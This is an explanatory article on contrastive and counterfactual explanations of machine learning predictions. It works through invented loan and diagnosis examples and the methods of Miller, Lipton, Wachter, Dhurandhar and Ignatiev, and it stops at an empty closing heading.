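# Contrastive explanations of machine learning predictions and the role of domain knowledge

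## What a contrastive question asks of a model

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. For a machine learning model, it gives the reason the model produced one output instead of another possible output, such as why a lender's software refused a loan instead of approving it, or why a program that reads chest scans reported pneumonia instead of heart failure. The model's actual output is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. Philosophers of science have worked on the idea since the 1970s. Miller's (2018) review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought it to the people who build explanations for AI systems.

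### The loan model and its applicant

Most work on contrastive explanations concerns classifiers. A classifier uses a list of features describing a case, such as an applicant's income or the number of legs on an insect, to assign the case to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure uses past cases to fit the rule that determines the class from the features. In many classifiers, this rule combines the features into a numerical score and then compares the score with a threshold.

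An invented lender will serve as the example. Its model is far simpler than a real one and has three features: income in thousands, years in the current job, and debt ratio, a percentage that sets what a person owes against what they earn. The score is

s = 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years in job − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.5

and the lender approves any application with s of at least 0. The applicant has an income of 30, two years in the job and a debt ratio of 40. Income adds 1.5 to the score and the job adds 0.4. Debt takes away 2.4 and the constant takes away another 0.5, so s = −1.0 and the lender refuses the loan.

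A score like this is hard to interpret on its own, so many models convert it to a probability. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and the applicant's score of −1.0 becomes 0.27, the model's probability of approval. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other. Here it is every combination of income, years and debt for which s is exactly 0. Plotted in three dimensions, the boundary is a plane, and the applicant is on the rejection side, with a score one point below 0.

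To explain why the lender refused, the usual tools produce a feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to one output. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It divides the difference between this output and the model's average output among the features, according to what each one adds when averaged over every order in which they could be added. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) notes that explanations in terms of the features of the given input are sometimes called "factual" or "evidence-based".

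A crude attribution for a model this small requires no tool, because the formula already shows that income adds 1.5, the job adds 0.4 and debt subtracts 2.4. This list is accurate, but it stays the same whatever the applicant wants explained.

### Why the answer changes with the foil

In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. The asker may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected the door to stay closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. "Elizabeth did not open the door" can't serve as the foil because it covers all of these alternatives.

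Much of the later work starts from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), he defended a causal view, on which to explain an event is to give its causes. But any event has many causes, and not all of them explain it. The spark and the oxygen both caused the fire, for example, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton chooses among causes using his difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. "Not-Q" refers to what actually happened where Q did not.

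In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses an example to show that a cause of an event may not explain a contrast. Smith has paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast. Similarly, a drought in India explains why a famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. The government's failure to store food may explain that difference.

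Lipton was arguing against David Lewis, who had proposed that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. If Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would have caused the Monash trip and would not have caused an Oxford one. But it would not explain why he chose Monash. Lipton's difference condition rules it out because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

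Explanations that meet the condition tend to be short because they leave out whatever the fact and foil have in common. They can be much shorter than a complete explanation. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain includes more than 20 events and 30 causes. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes that the engine also needs to run, and a mechanic who removed one of those might only stop the engine. The owner wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, which narrows the search to the fault.

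Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows the same saving in software. A BDI agent is a program that picks its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the example, the agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card so that it can use the kitchen. Asked simply why it fetched the card, it returns six factors:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
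- a staff card was available
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to the coffee shop

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The method leaves out every goal and condition that lies behind both actions. If the question doesn't state a foil, the method combines the answers for all the foils that were open to the agent, which adds back some of the explanation's length.

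### What Miller claimed for AI

Miller complained that researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user can follow. He surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation and drew four findings. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, which is called the foil. They expect one or two causes and rarely want the full set, and explainers choose those causes with predictable biases. People find causes more satisfying than statistics. An explanation is part of a conversation, so it depends on what each side believes the other already knows.

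Miller thought the first finding might be the most important for AI. He saw a difficulty in it, because people often just ask "Why X?" and leave the program to work out the foil. He also saw an opportunity, because a program can answer a contrastive question fully without tracing every cause of its output. A foil also shows which part of the model the user has failed to understand. He criticized most of the systems that accepted "why not?" questions for explaining the fact and the foil separately, without identifying the difference between the two explanations.

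His own illustration is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Asked why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the program answers that it counted eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention the eyes or wings. When the user objects that an octopus also has eight legs, the program can only reply that it classifies nothing but arthropods. When the foil isn't one of the model's classes, the answer is about the program's purpose rather than the picture.

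Researchers in language processing took up the argument quickly. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) built a text classifier that highlights the words behind its decision. They made the highlights contrastive because, they argued, people find little meaning in explanations that aren't. They believed their classifier was the first such system in their field.

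The review's evidence comes largely from people explaining human actions and physical events to one another. It is reasonable to expect that people want the same kind of explanation from software, but the review hasn't shown this. Winikoff tested contrastive answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred them, and some that the answers raised trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. These are all impressions, and a person can feel more trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. Winikoff also compared giving explanations with giving none. He found no clear benefit, and in some situations the full explanation did worse than none.

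Miller also writes that people are good at inferring an unstated foil. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how they do it. They gave 200 participants in the United States 15 short scenes, one of which ends with Sally opening a window in a hot room. One group chose which alternative a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. The three judgments overlap considerably, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps. It suggests that people pick the foil with hindsight, after the outcome has changed their view of the scene. A program that assumed the foil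 was the most likely outcome beforehand would therefore sometimes answer the wrong question.

Philosophers still dispute the strong form of Miller's claim, that every why-question has a foil. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) reviews the arguments. The case for the claim rests on examples like that of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. The question seems to have no definite answer until someone supplies the foil.

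Opponents reply that explaining "P rather than Q" always includes explaining P, so the contrast can't be basic. Lipton's counterexample is that his taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it leaves open why he went out at all. Gijsbers treats contrastive explanations as fragments of a complete explanation that nobody ever manages to give. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* sets out a compatibilist view on which the dispute is merely about language. The dispute matters little for machine learning. If Gijsbers is right, there was nothing wrong with the list of contributions to the applicant's score. It contained material for several answers, and the applicant needed one of them.

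### A foil that never happened and a second real case

The refused applicant can ask the lender two similar questions. "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" has a foil that never happened. "Why did you refuse me when you accepted her?" compares two real cases with different outcomes. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose scheme Miller reports, list these as separate types of question. They also include a contrast over time, which would cover an applicant the lender approved last year but refuses now.

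A question that makes a comparison with a real person is easier to answer, at least when the two people are alike. The invented lender accepted the three customers below.

| | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Debt ratio (%) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30 | 2 | 40 | −1.0 | refuse |
| Ruth | 30 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | approve |
| Nadia | 60 | 2 | 40 | 0.5 | approve |
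| Joan | 45 | 10 | 50 | 0.75 | approve |

Debt alone explains why the applicant's result differs from Ruth's, because everything else matches. In the comparison with Nadia, the explanation is income alone, even though debt is the largest negative term in the applicant's score and would come first in any list of attributions. The comparison with Joan is harder, because her extra years in the job add 1.6 and her extra income adds 0.75, while her extra debt subtracts 0.6. The extra years alone would have put the applicant over the threshold and the extra income alone would not, which is some reason to mention the years first. But Lipton admits that his account doesn't yet settle which differences to cite when there are several and some offset others.

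The question "Why refuse me rather than approve me?" doesn't compare the applicant with another person, such as Ruth or Nadia. This makes it vague, because if the lender had approved the applicant, the income might have been different, or the debt, or a little of each. Lipton found the same vagueness in everyday why-questions and thought it was one reason people bring in a real comparison. Comparing the applicant with Ruth holds fixed everything the two share. In his view, a question about the other person is often a stand-in for a question about oneself. An experimenter would ideally compare a case with the same case in a world where the outcome was different, but nobody can observe such a world, so a similar case from this one is used instead.

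That seems right for Smith and his illness. It fits loans less well, since an applicant who suspects favouritism does want to know about her. Gijsbers thinks the two kinds of contrast are very different and leaves comparisons between people out of his discussion.

Recent papers in logic use the same vocabulary for two kinds of contrastive explanation, so readers have to check which kind a writer means. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) takes the foil to be an event that did not occur. In *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025), the fact and the foil concern two individuals, and the explanation separates what holds for both from what holds only for the first. *Why this and not that?* (2025) gives the example of asking why two people with similar backgrounds received different credit risk levels.

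The comparison that Lipton thought out of reach takes a few seconds with a model. Anyone with access to the lender's software can enter the same applicant with a debt ratio of 20 and get a score of 0.2, without first finding Ruth. The result is a fact about the model, and the software has no information about whether the applicant could ever halve the debt.

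## How contrastive explanations are defined and computed

Halving the debt ratio is one of many changes that would have won the applicant approval. Researchers have to define which change counts as the explanation and find it without trying every possible input. Their definitions are based on four ideas: the smallest change to the input, the parts of the input that are present or missing, the sets of features that determine the output, and the difference between the causes of the fact and the causes of the foil.

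### The smallest change that reaches the foil

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have given a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. An ideal counterfactual changes the variables' values as little as possible. The customer can use the explanation without understanding the model, and the bank can give it without disclosing how the model works.

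Finding one is a minimisation problem:

minimise over x′: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, x′ is the changed input, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the distance between the two inputs. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature k by that feature's typical spread and adding up the results:

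d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD is the median absolute deviation. Half of the past cases lie within this distance of the feature's median. Without the division, the answer would depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands, for example, a rise of 20,000 would count as a change of only 2.

Suppose the lender's past applicants have spreads of 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 8 for debt ratio. The applicant's score is one point too low, and changing any one of the three features can raise it enough.

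| Feature | Change needed | Spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Years in job | +5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Debt ratio (%) | −16.7 | 8 | 2.08 |

The smallest change that leads to approval is in time at the job, so the explanation is "If you had been in your job five more years, the lender would have approved you." The method finds this change by solving the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time. With λ at 1, the solution adds only 0.8 years and leaves the score at −0.83, while with λ at 10 it adds 4.6 years and the score is −0.08. As λ rises further, the solution approaches five years and a score of 0.

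Combining changes to several features doesn't reduce the total distance. Each unit of distance raises the score by 0.6 if it goes on years, 0.5 if it goes on income and 0.48 if it goes on debt, so the smallest total change is to years alone. Distances that add up absolute changes tend to produce answers that change few features, which is partly why Wachter and colleagues recommend them. If the method squared the changes before adding them, the applicant would need to earn about 6 thousand more, stay in the job 2.1 years longer and cut the debt ratio by 4.6 points. The three distances in the table are also close together, so the answer is sensitive to how the features are scaled. If the spread of income were 13 instead of 10, the answer would be to raise income by 20 thousand and leave years in the job unchanged.

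In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They then searched for changes that would make the network predict an average result. With plain squared distances, the search produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave a grade average of 8.4 to a student who had 2.7. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change to them counted as small. With the weighted absolute distance, the grade averages stayed the same. One student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

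For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual changed their race along with their exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race had no effect, because it covers only some of the facts the output depends on. For the same reason, the applicant's five years don't show that income was irrelevant.

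The method treats the features as independent. It adds five years to the applicant's time in the job and leaves the income at 30, although most people's pay would rise over those years. Wachter and colleagues accepted this because they thought it would be extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of the links between, say, age, pregnancies and body mass index, and then to explain it to a lay audience. They also had in mind people who check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

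Wachter and colleagues compute counterfactuals with a calculation that was already used to attack image classifiers. An attacker looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it, and the change is often too faint to see. With a suitable measure of distance, such a change is a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person because the altered picture lies slightly outside the set of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the changed input has to be possible as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images.

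### What is present and what is missing

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, adapted the techniques of those attacks to produce explanations, including for images. Their Contrastive Explanations Method gives two-part explanations, a form they took from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is a factor whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever fit both illnesses, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

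To find a pertinent negative, the method adds something, δ, to the input x. It chooses the δ that minimises

c · f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term is the original class's score after the addition minus the highest score of any other class. It falls as another class's score rises relative to the original's, and stops falling once that score is higher by a chosen margin, κ. The next two terms, the sums of the absolute and squared changes, keep the addition small and confined to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises additions that make the input look unnatural.

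For a pertinent positive, δ is a part of the input, and the method passes only that part to the model. The first term falls as the score for the original class rises relative to the others, so the method finds a small part of the input that is enough for the original classification. In both searches, c has the same role as λ in Wachter and colleagues' method. It starts at 0.1, and the method multiplies it by ten whenever 1,000 steps fail to produce the required class.

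Applying this to the loan requires deciding what absence means. In a picture of a white digit on black, a black pixel has the value zero and counts as absent. Suppose that zero also means absence in the loan application, that the method measures changes in units of each feature's spread, and that β is 0.1 with no autoencoder. The pertinent negative is then about 8 thousand more in income and three more years in the job. Debt is the largest negative term in the applicant's score, but it can't appear in the pertinent negative because the method may only add to the input and more debt would lower the score. If the lender had recorded 100 minus the debt ratio instead of the debt ratio itself, a lower debt would have counted as an addition.

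The pertinent positive is empty because an application with zeros in every field scores −0.5, which is already low enough for the model to reject it. If the pertinent positive must score as low as the full application, at −1.0, it is a debt ratio of 8.3 with no income and no job. This describes the formula accurately, but it would be an odd explanation to give a borrower. The method suits images better, because absence has an obvious meaning in them.

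Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their contrastive explanation method on handwritten digits, invoices and brain scans. For one picture of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the digit into a 5. Staff at a large corporation had labelled the invoices as low, medium or high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the supporting features from LIME and 88.2% of those from layerwise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers. The difference between the pertinent positives and layerwise relevance propagation is equivalent to about one invoice in 45. The experts judged whether an explanation suited the risk label, which it can do without matching what the network used.

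The brain scans came from people with and without autism, and the neural network that classified them was right only 61% of the time. In ten scans, the explanations identified under-connection in one brain network and over-connection in another, consistent with earlier studies. This is weak support for the explanations, because ten scans are few and the classifier is often wrong. Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran their explanations through the models. Every pertinent positive kept the original class, and every pertinent negative changed it. The method searches for inputs with these properties, so the check shows only that the search succeeded.

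### Sets of features that settle the output

Searches like these can stop too early on a complicated model and miss a better answer. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues give definitions that a logic solver can check exactly in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). They represent the real case as a set τ of feature values and write M for the statement that the model gives the actual output.

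- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of values σ from τ that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take: σ ⊨ M.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of values ρ from τ such that, once they are free to vary, the remaining values no longer guarantee the output: τ ∖ ρ ⊭ M.

A set of features is minimal if, after removing any one of them, the rest could no longer change the output. This use of "contrastive explanation" is narrower than Miller's because it covers which features could change the output but not how much they would have to change.

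The model would approve the loan if the applicant's income were 50, if their time in the job were seven years, or if their debt ratio were 23.3, with the other two features unchanged in each case. Each feature is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself. No two of the applicant's values guarantee refusal, because changing the third could lead to approval, so the only abductive explanation contains all three.

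In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) criticises popular attribution tools because the same explanation can be consistent with two different outputs. He mentions an explanation that was consistent with both declining and approving a bank loan. The explanation "Your debt ratio is 40" would have this fault, because Nadia's ratio is also 40 and the lender approved her.

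Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The features in a contrastive explanation can change the output if they vary while the others stay fixed, so guaranteeing the output requires fixing at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. The applicant's contrastive explanations are {income}, {years} and {debt}, so the only minimal hitting set, and therefore the only abductive explanation, is {income, years, debt}. For the same reason, a feature that forms a contrastive explanation on its own appears in every abductive one.

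The theorem is more informative when single changes aren't enough. Suppose the application is for a small loan, and the form accepts no income above 40 and no more than five years in the job. Raising the income can now add at most 0.5 to the applicant's score, and more years at most 0.6. Neither change alone reverses the refusal, but both together do. The contrastive explanations become {debt} and {income, years}, and the minimal hitting sets are {debt, income} and {debt, years}. Both hitting sets guarantee refusal, since the best possible score is −0.4 with the debt ratio at 40 and the income at 30, and −0.5 with the debt ratio at 40 and two years in the job. The applicant and the formula are the same as before, so the explanations changed only because the permitted values did.

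A program can compute a contrastive explanation by first letting every feature vary and requiring approval. It then goes through the features one at a time, fixing each at its real value if approval is still possible. On the original form, approval is still possible with income fixed at 30 and time in the job fixed at two years. Fixing the debt ratio too would rule out approval, so debt stays free and the explanation is {debt}. If the program fixed the debt ratio first, it would end with income or years instead.

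At each step, the program must check whether the model could still approve the loan. For most models, this requires a solver that uses search or proof. The check is easier for the loan model because it is almost monotonic. Marques-Silva defines a monotonic classifier as one in which raising a feature never lowers the class, and the loan model meets this definition if the lender records 100 minus the debt ratio instead of the ratio itself. The program then only has to set the free features to their best permitted values and run the model once.

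Ignatiev and colleagues listed every contrastive and abductive explanation for models made of many small decision trees, using six datasets. For the 1,000 cases in the German credit data, this took about 17 seconds per case and produced an average of 67 contrastive explanations and 59 abductive ones. The contrastive explanations tended to be shorter, and many named a single feature, which makes them easier to read. But the definition doesn't include a distance, so it provides no basis for choosing which contrastive explanation to show a borrower.

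A full list can still help the people who build a model. The same researchers trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. Changing a single pixel in a real 6 often changed the output, and many of these pixels were at the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, which real digits rarely have, and the model was relying on this defect.

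The 2025 framework in *Why this and not that?* extends the logical approach to two real cases. It returns three statements: one true of the first case, one true of the second, and one true of both. Each case's own statement and the shared one must together guarantee that case's output. The three statements should be as short as possible in total, and among equally short answers the framework prefers the one with the longest shared statement.

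For the applicant and Ruth, the two distinguishing statements are "the debt ratio is 40" and "the debt ratio is 20". The shared statement is "the income is 30 and the applicant has been in the job for two years". A list of differences would omit it, but it belongs in the answer because a debt ratio of 40 leads to refusal only in combination with the other two values. In general, computing such answers is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than those satisfiability solvers are built for. The evidence that the framework is usable in practice is a prototype with three case studies.

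### The difference between two sets of causes

Lipton's difference condition was about causes, but none of these definitions involves causes. Miller returned to them in a paper also titled *Contrastive Explanation*, using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. In such a model, X = x is an actual cause of an event if (1) X = x and the event both occurred, (2) the event would not have occurred if X had taken some other value while certain other variables kept their real values, and (3) no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

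A contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, that meets five conditions:

- X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact, P.
- The foil, Q, did not occur.
- In some hypothetical version of the situation, X = y would be at least part of a cause of Q.
- The two halves of the pair have no values in common, which is Miller's version of the difference condition.
- The pair includes as many variables as the other conditions allow.

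Miller tests this on his arthropod program. When asked why it labelled a picture a bee rather than a fly, the program can give two pairs: a stinger against no stinger, and four wings against two. Having six legs is an actual cause of the label "bee", but flies also have six legs, so the difference condition excludes it.

In the loan example, income, years and debt are each an actual cause of the refusal, because changing any one of them could reverse it. The contrastive causes include an income of 30 rather than 50, two years rather than seven, and a debt ratio of 40 rather than 23.3. They also include an income of 30 rather than 60, because the definition does not require the smallest possible change.

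Miller gives a separate definition for comparisons between two real cases, in which the second half of the pair must be a cause of what happened in the second case. With Ruth, this correctly leaves only the debt ratio, 40 against 20. With Joan, the pair "40 against 50" is strangely also a contrastive cause, even though her heavier debt worked against her. Her debt ratio of 50 counts as a cause of her approval because the lender would have refused her if the ratio had been much higher. The definition requires only that a variable mattered in both cases and differed between them, regardless of the direction of the difference. A more general version also covers contrasts over time in which the model itself has changed, and the explanation can then include the equation that the lender altered.

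In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller represents what a person knows as the set of situations they consider possible. A cause explains something to that person only if they were unsure of it beforehand, and a good explanation leaves out anything unnecessary. Suppose a spider in a picture has lost a leg and the program labels it "unknown". For someone who hadn't counted the legs, the explanation is that the spider has seven and would need eight. In its basic form, this definition assumes that the person knows the model but lacks some facts about the case. The opposite is usually true of a refused borrower, who knows their own income and debt but has never seen the lender's formula.

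### Where contrastive and counterfactual explanations part

Miller proved that when the fact and the foil are the only possible outcomes, a contrastive cause involves the same variables as an ordinary actual cause. The lender can only approve or refuse, so any change that ends the refusal produces an approval. A counterfactual explanation therefore also answers the contrastive question, and nobody has to name the foil.

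A counterfactual and a contrastive explanation can differ when there is a third outcome. Suppose the lender now sends applications with scores from −0.5 up to 0 to a loan officer. The smallest change that ends the applicant's refusal is 2.5 more years in the job, a change of size 0.83. This is a correct counterfactual, but it only gets the application sent to the officer. The answer to "Why refuse me rather than approve me?" is still five more years in the job.

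The formula from Wachter and colleagues lets the user pick the foil, the class to contrast with the prediction, by setting the target output. The Contrastive Explanations Method always uses the highest-scoring other class as the foil. For one medium-risk invoice, that was high risk, which scored higher than low risk. The explanation was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties, which doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the invoice wasn't low risk. The step-by-step method of Ignatiev and colleagues can be used with a named class, but their theorem about hitting sets covers only the question "Why not something else?"

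Even with the right foil, the smallest change that would give a case another label can differ from the shortest reason for that label. *Why this and not that?* gives an example with seabirds. One rule labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. Another labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. Suppose a bird is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink it. But the shortest sufficient reason for calling any bird a seagull is that it has no pouch, is small and has a grey wing. An explanation that compares the shortest reasons for the two labels therefore mentions a grey wing, which this bird doesn't need to become a seagull because it already has a white body and webbed feet.

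## Choosing the alternative to compare with

When a model has three or more possible outputs, someone has to choose the foil, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model diagnoses patients from three symptoms. Each diagnosis has a weight for each symptom, and its score is the sum of the weights for the symptoms the patient has. The model outputs the diagnosis with the highest score.

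| | Fever | Cough | Swollen ankles | Score with fever and cough only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bronchitis | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

A model predicts pneumonia for a patient with a fever and a cough but no swelling. A feature attribution would assign 2 points each to the fever and the cough, regardless of what the doctor wanted to know.

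Suppose the doctor asks why the output was pneumonia rather than heart failure. Pneumonia leads by 3 points, 2 from the fever and 1 from the cough. The absence of ankle swelling is also part of the answer, because swelling would have raised heart failure to 5 points and changed the diagnosis. If the doctor asks about bronchitis instead, the lead is 1.5 points, all from the fever. The cough is not part of this answer because it adds 2 points to both diagnoses, and neither is the absence of ankle swelling, because swelling would add nothing to either.

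The bronchitis question has a contrastive answer but no counterfactual one, because no combination of these symptoms puts bronchitis ahead. Without the fever, pneumonia and bronchitis tie at 2 points.

### Separating two classes inside a network

These subtractions are easy because the model assigns weights directly to symptoms. A neural network first converts the input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and a reader can rarely interpret any single number in it. But the last step in most classifiers works like the invented model. Each class has its own weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses this step to isolate the part of the representation that separates two classes.

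Write h for the representation, and subtract the foil's weights from the fact's to get the contrastive direction, u = w_fact − w_foil. The fact outscores the foil exactly when u · h is positive. The method then keeps only the part of h that lies along u:

C(h) = (u · h / u · u) u

Whatever it discards affects both classes' scores equally and so can't explain why one beat the other.

The patient's symptoms can serve as a representation, h = (1, 1, 0). For pneumonia against bronchitis, u is (1.5, 0, 0) and the result is (1, 0, 0), which leaves only the fever. For pneumonia against heart failure, u is (2, 1, −4) and the result is about (0.29, 0.14, −0.57). The entry for swelling, which is zero in the patient's record, is now the largest in absolute value.

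To measure how much one feature matters to a contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and run the model again. They compare the fact's share of the probability that the two classes hold between them, before and after the removal:

p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

In this notation, p stands for the probabilities before the change and q for those after. If the invented model makes probabilities proportional to e^score, as is usual, removing the cough lowers pneumonia's share against heart failure from 0.95 to 0.88 but leaves its share against bronchitis at 0.82. Removing the fever lowers pneumonia's share by 0.22 against heart failure and by 0.32 against bronchitis.

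The same measure can rank the foils for a single feature, which is useful for finding faults. Jacovi and colleagues trained a network to predict which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography, then removed information about gender from its representation. The largest effect was on the choice of paralegal over attorney, at 0.804. The largest effect for any other predicted profession was 0.225, for professor over teacher. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men, so the network was apparently using gender to separate two jobs with similar biographies. An attribution for "paralegal" might have included gender, but it wouldn't have shown that gender was helping to rule out attorney in particular.

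Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such networks tend to conclude that a sentence follows if all its main words also appear in the first sentence. This overlap strongly affected the network's choice of "follows" over "neither" (0.433) but barely affected its choice of "follows" over "contradicts" (0.006). In some of the network's mistakes that they examined, the words that an ordinary explanation picked out usually matched those for one particular foil, often the correct label. An explanation that names no foil may therefore still depend on one, and the reader cannot tell which.

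The method examines only the last layer, so it can miss a concept that the network used in earlier layers. The technique for removing gender removes only what a linear model can detect, so some trace of gender may survive in a more complicated form.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applies the subtraction to image classifiers. It divides the gap between two classes' scores among automatically extracted visual concepts, and separates each concept's effect on the fact from its effect on the foil. Without that separation, cough and swollen ankles would look the same in the invented model. Both contribute nothing to the gap between pneumonia and bronchitis, although cough strongly supports both diagnoses and swollen ankles support neither. On pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Visser and colleagues found behaviour specific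 to a pair that ordinary concept scores did not capture.

### Where the foil comes from

All of these calculations accept any class as the foil, so a program still needs a way to pick one. *Rethinking Explanations* narrows the choice by requiring the foil to be the same type of statement as the fact. If the fact is that a company hired Alice, the foil can be that it hired Bob. If the fact is that Bob is a theorist, the foil can be that he is an AI expert. For the patient, this rule still allows both heart failure and bronchitis as foils.

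The easiest choice is the model's runner-up, the class with the next highest score. It suits an engineer who wants to know which classes the model comes close to confusing. For the patient, the runner-up is bronchitis, so a doctor who suspected heart failure would be told about the fever but not the ankles. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, object to such foils because the model's closest alternative may not be the one a person has in mind.

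Another option is to ask the user which outcome they expected or wanted, as Koopman and Renooij (2021) do in *Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks*. Their models are Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of an outcome from a set of linked variables. The explanation combines an abductive explanation, which guarantees the fact, with a minimal set of changed values that would produce the foil. If the invented model predicted pneumonia and the user expected heart failure, the explanation would be that a fever without swollen ankles is enough for pneumonia, with or without a cough, and that swollen ankles would have changed the output to heart failure.

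Koopman and Renooij include the guarantee to persuade the user that the fact is correct. But it concerns the model's output, so a doctor who doubts the model has no reason to be persuaded. Asking the user for an alternative also adds a step to every decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people disliked getting a program's advice after giving their own answer.

A program can avoid the extra step by using a foil from the field, such as the treatment a clinical guideline recommends, or by working out what the user probably expects.

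### Predictions that conflict with expectations

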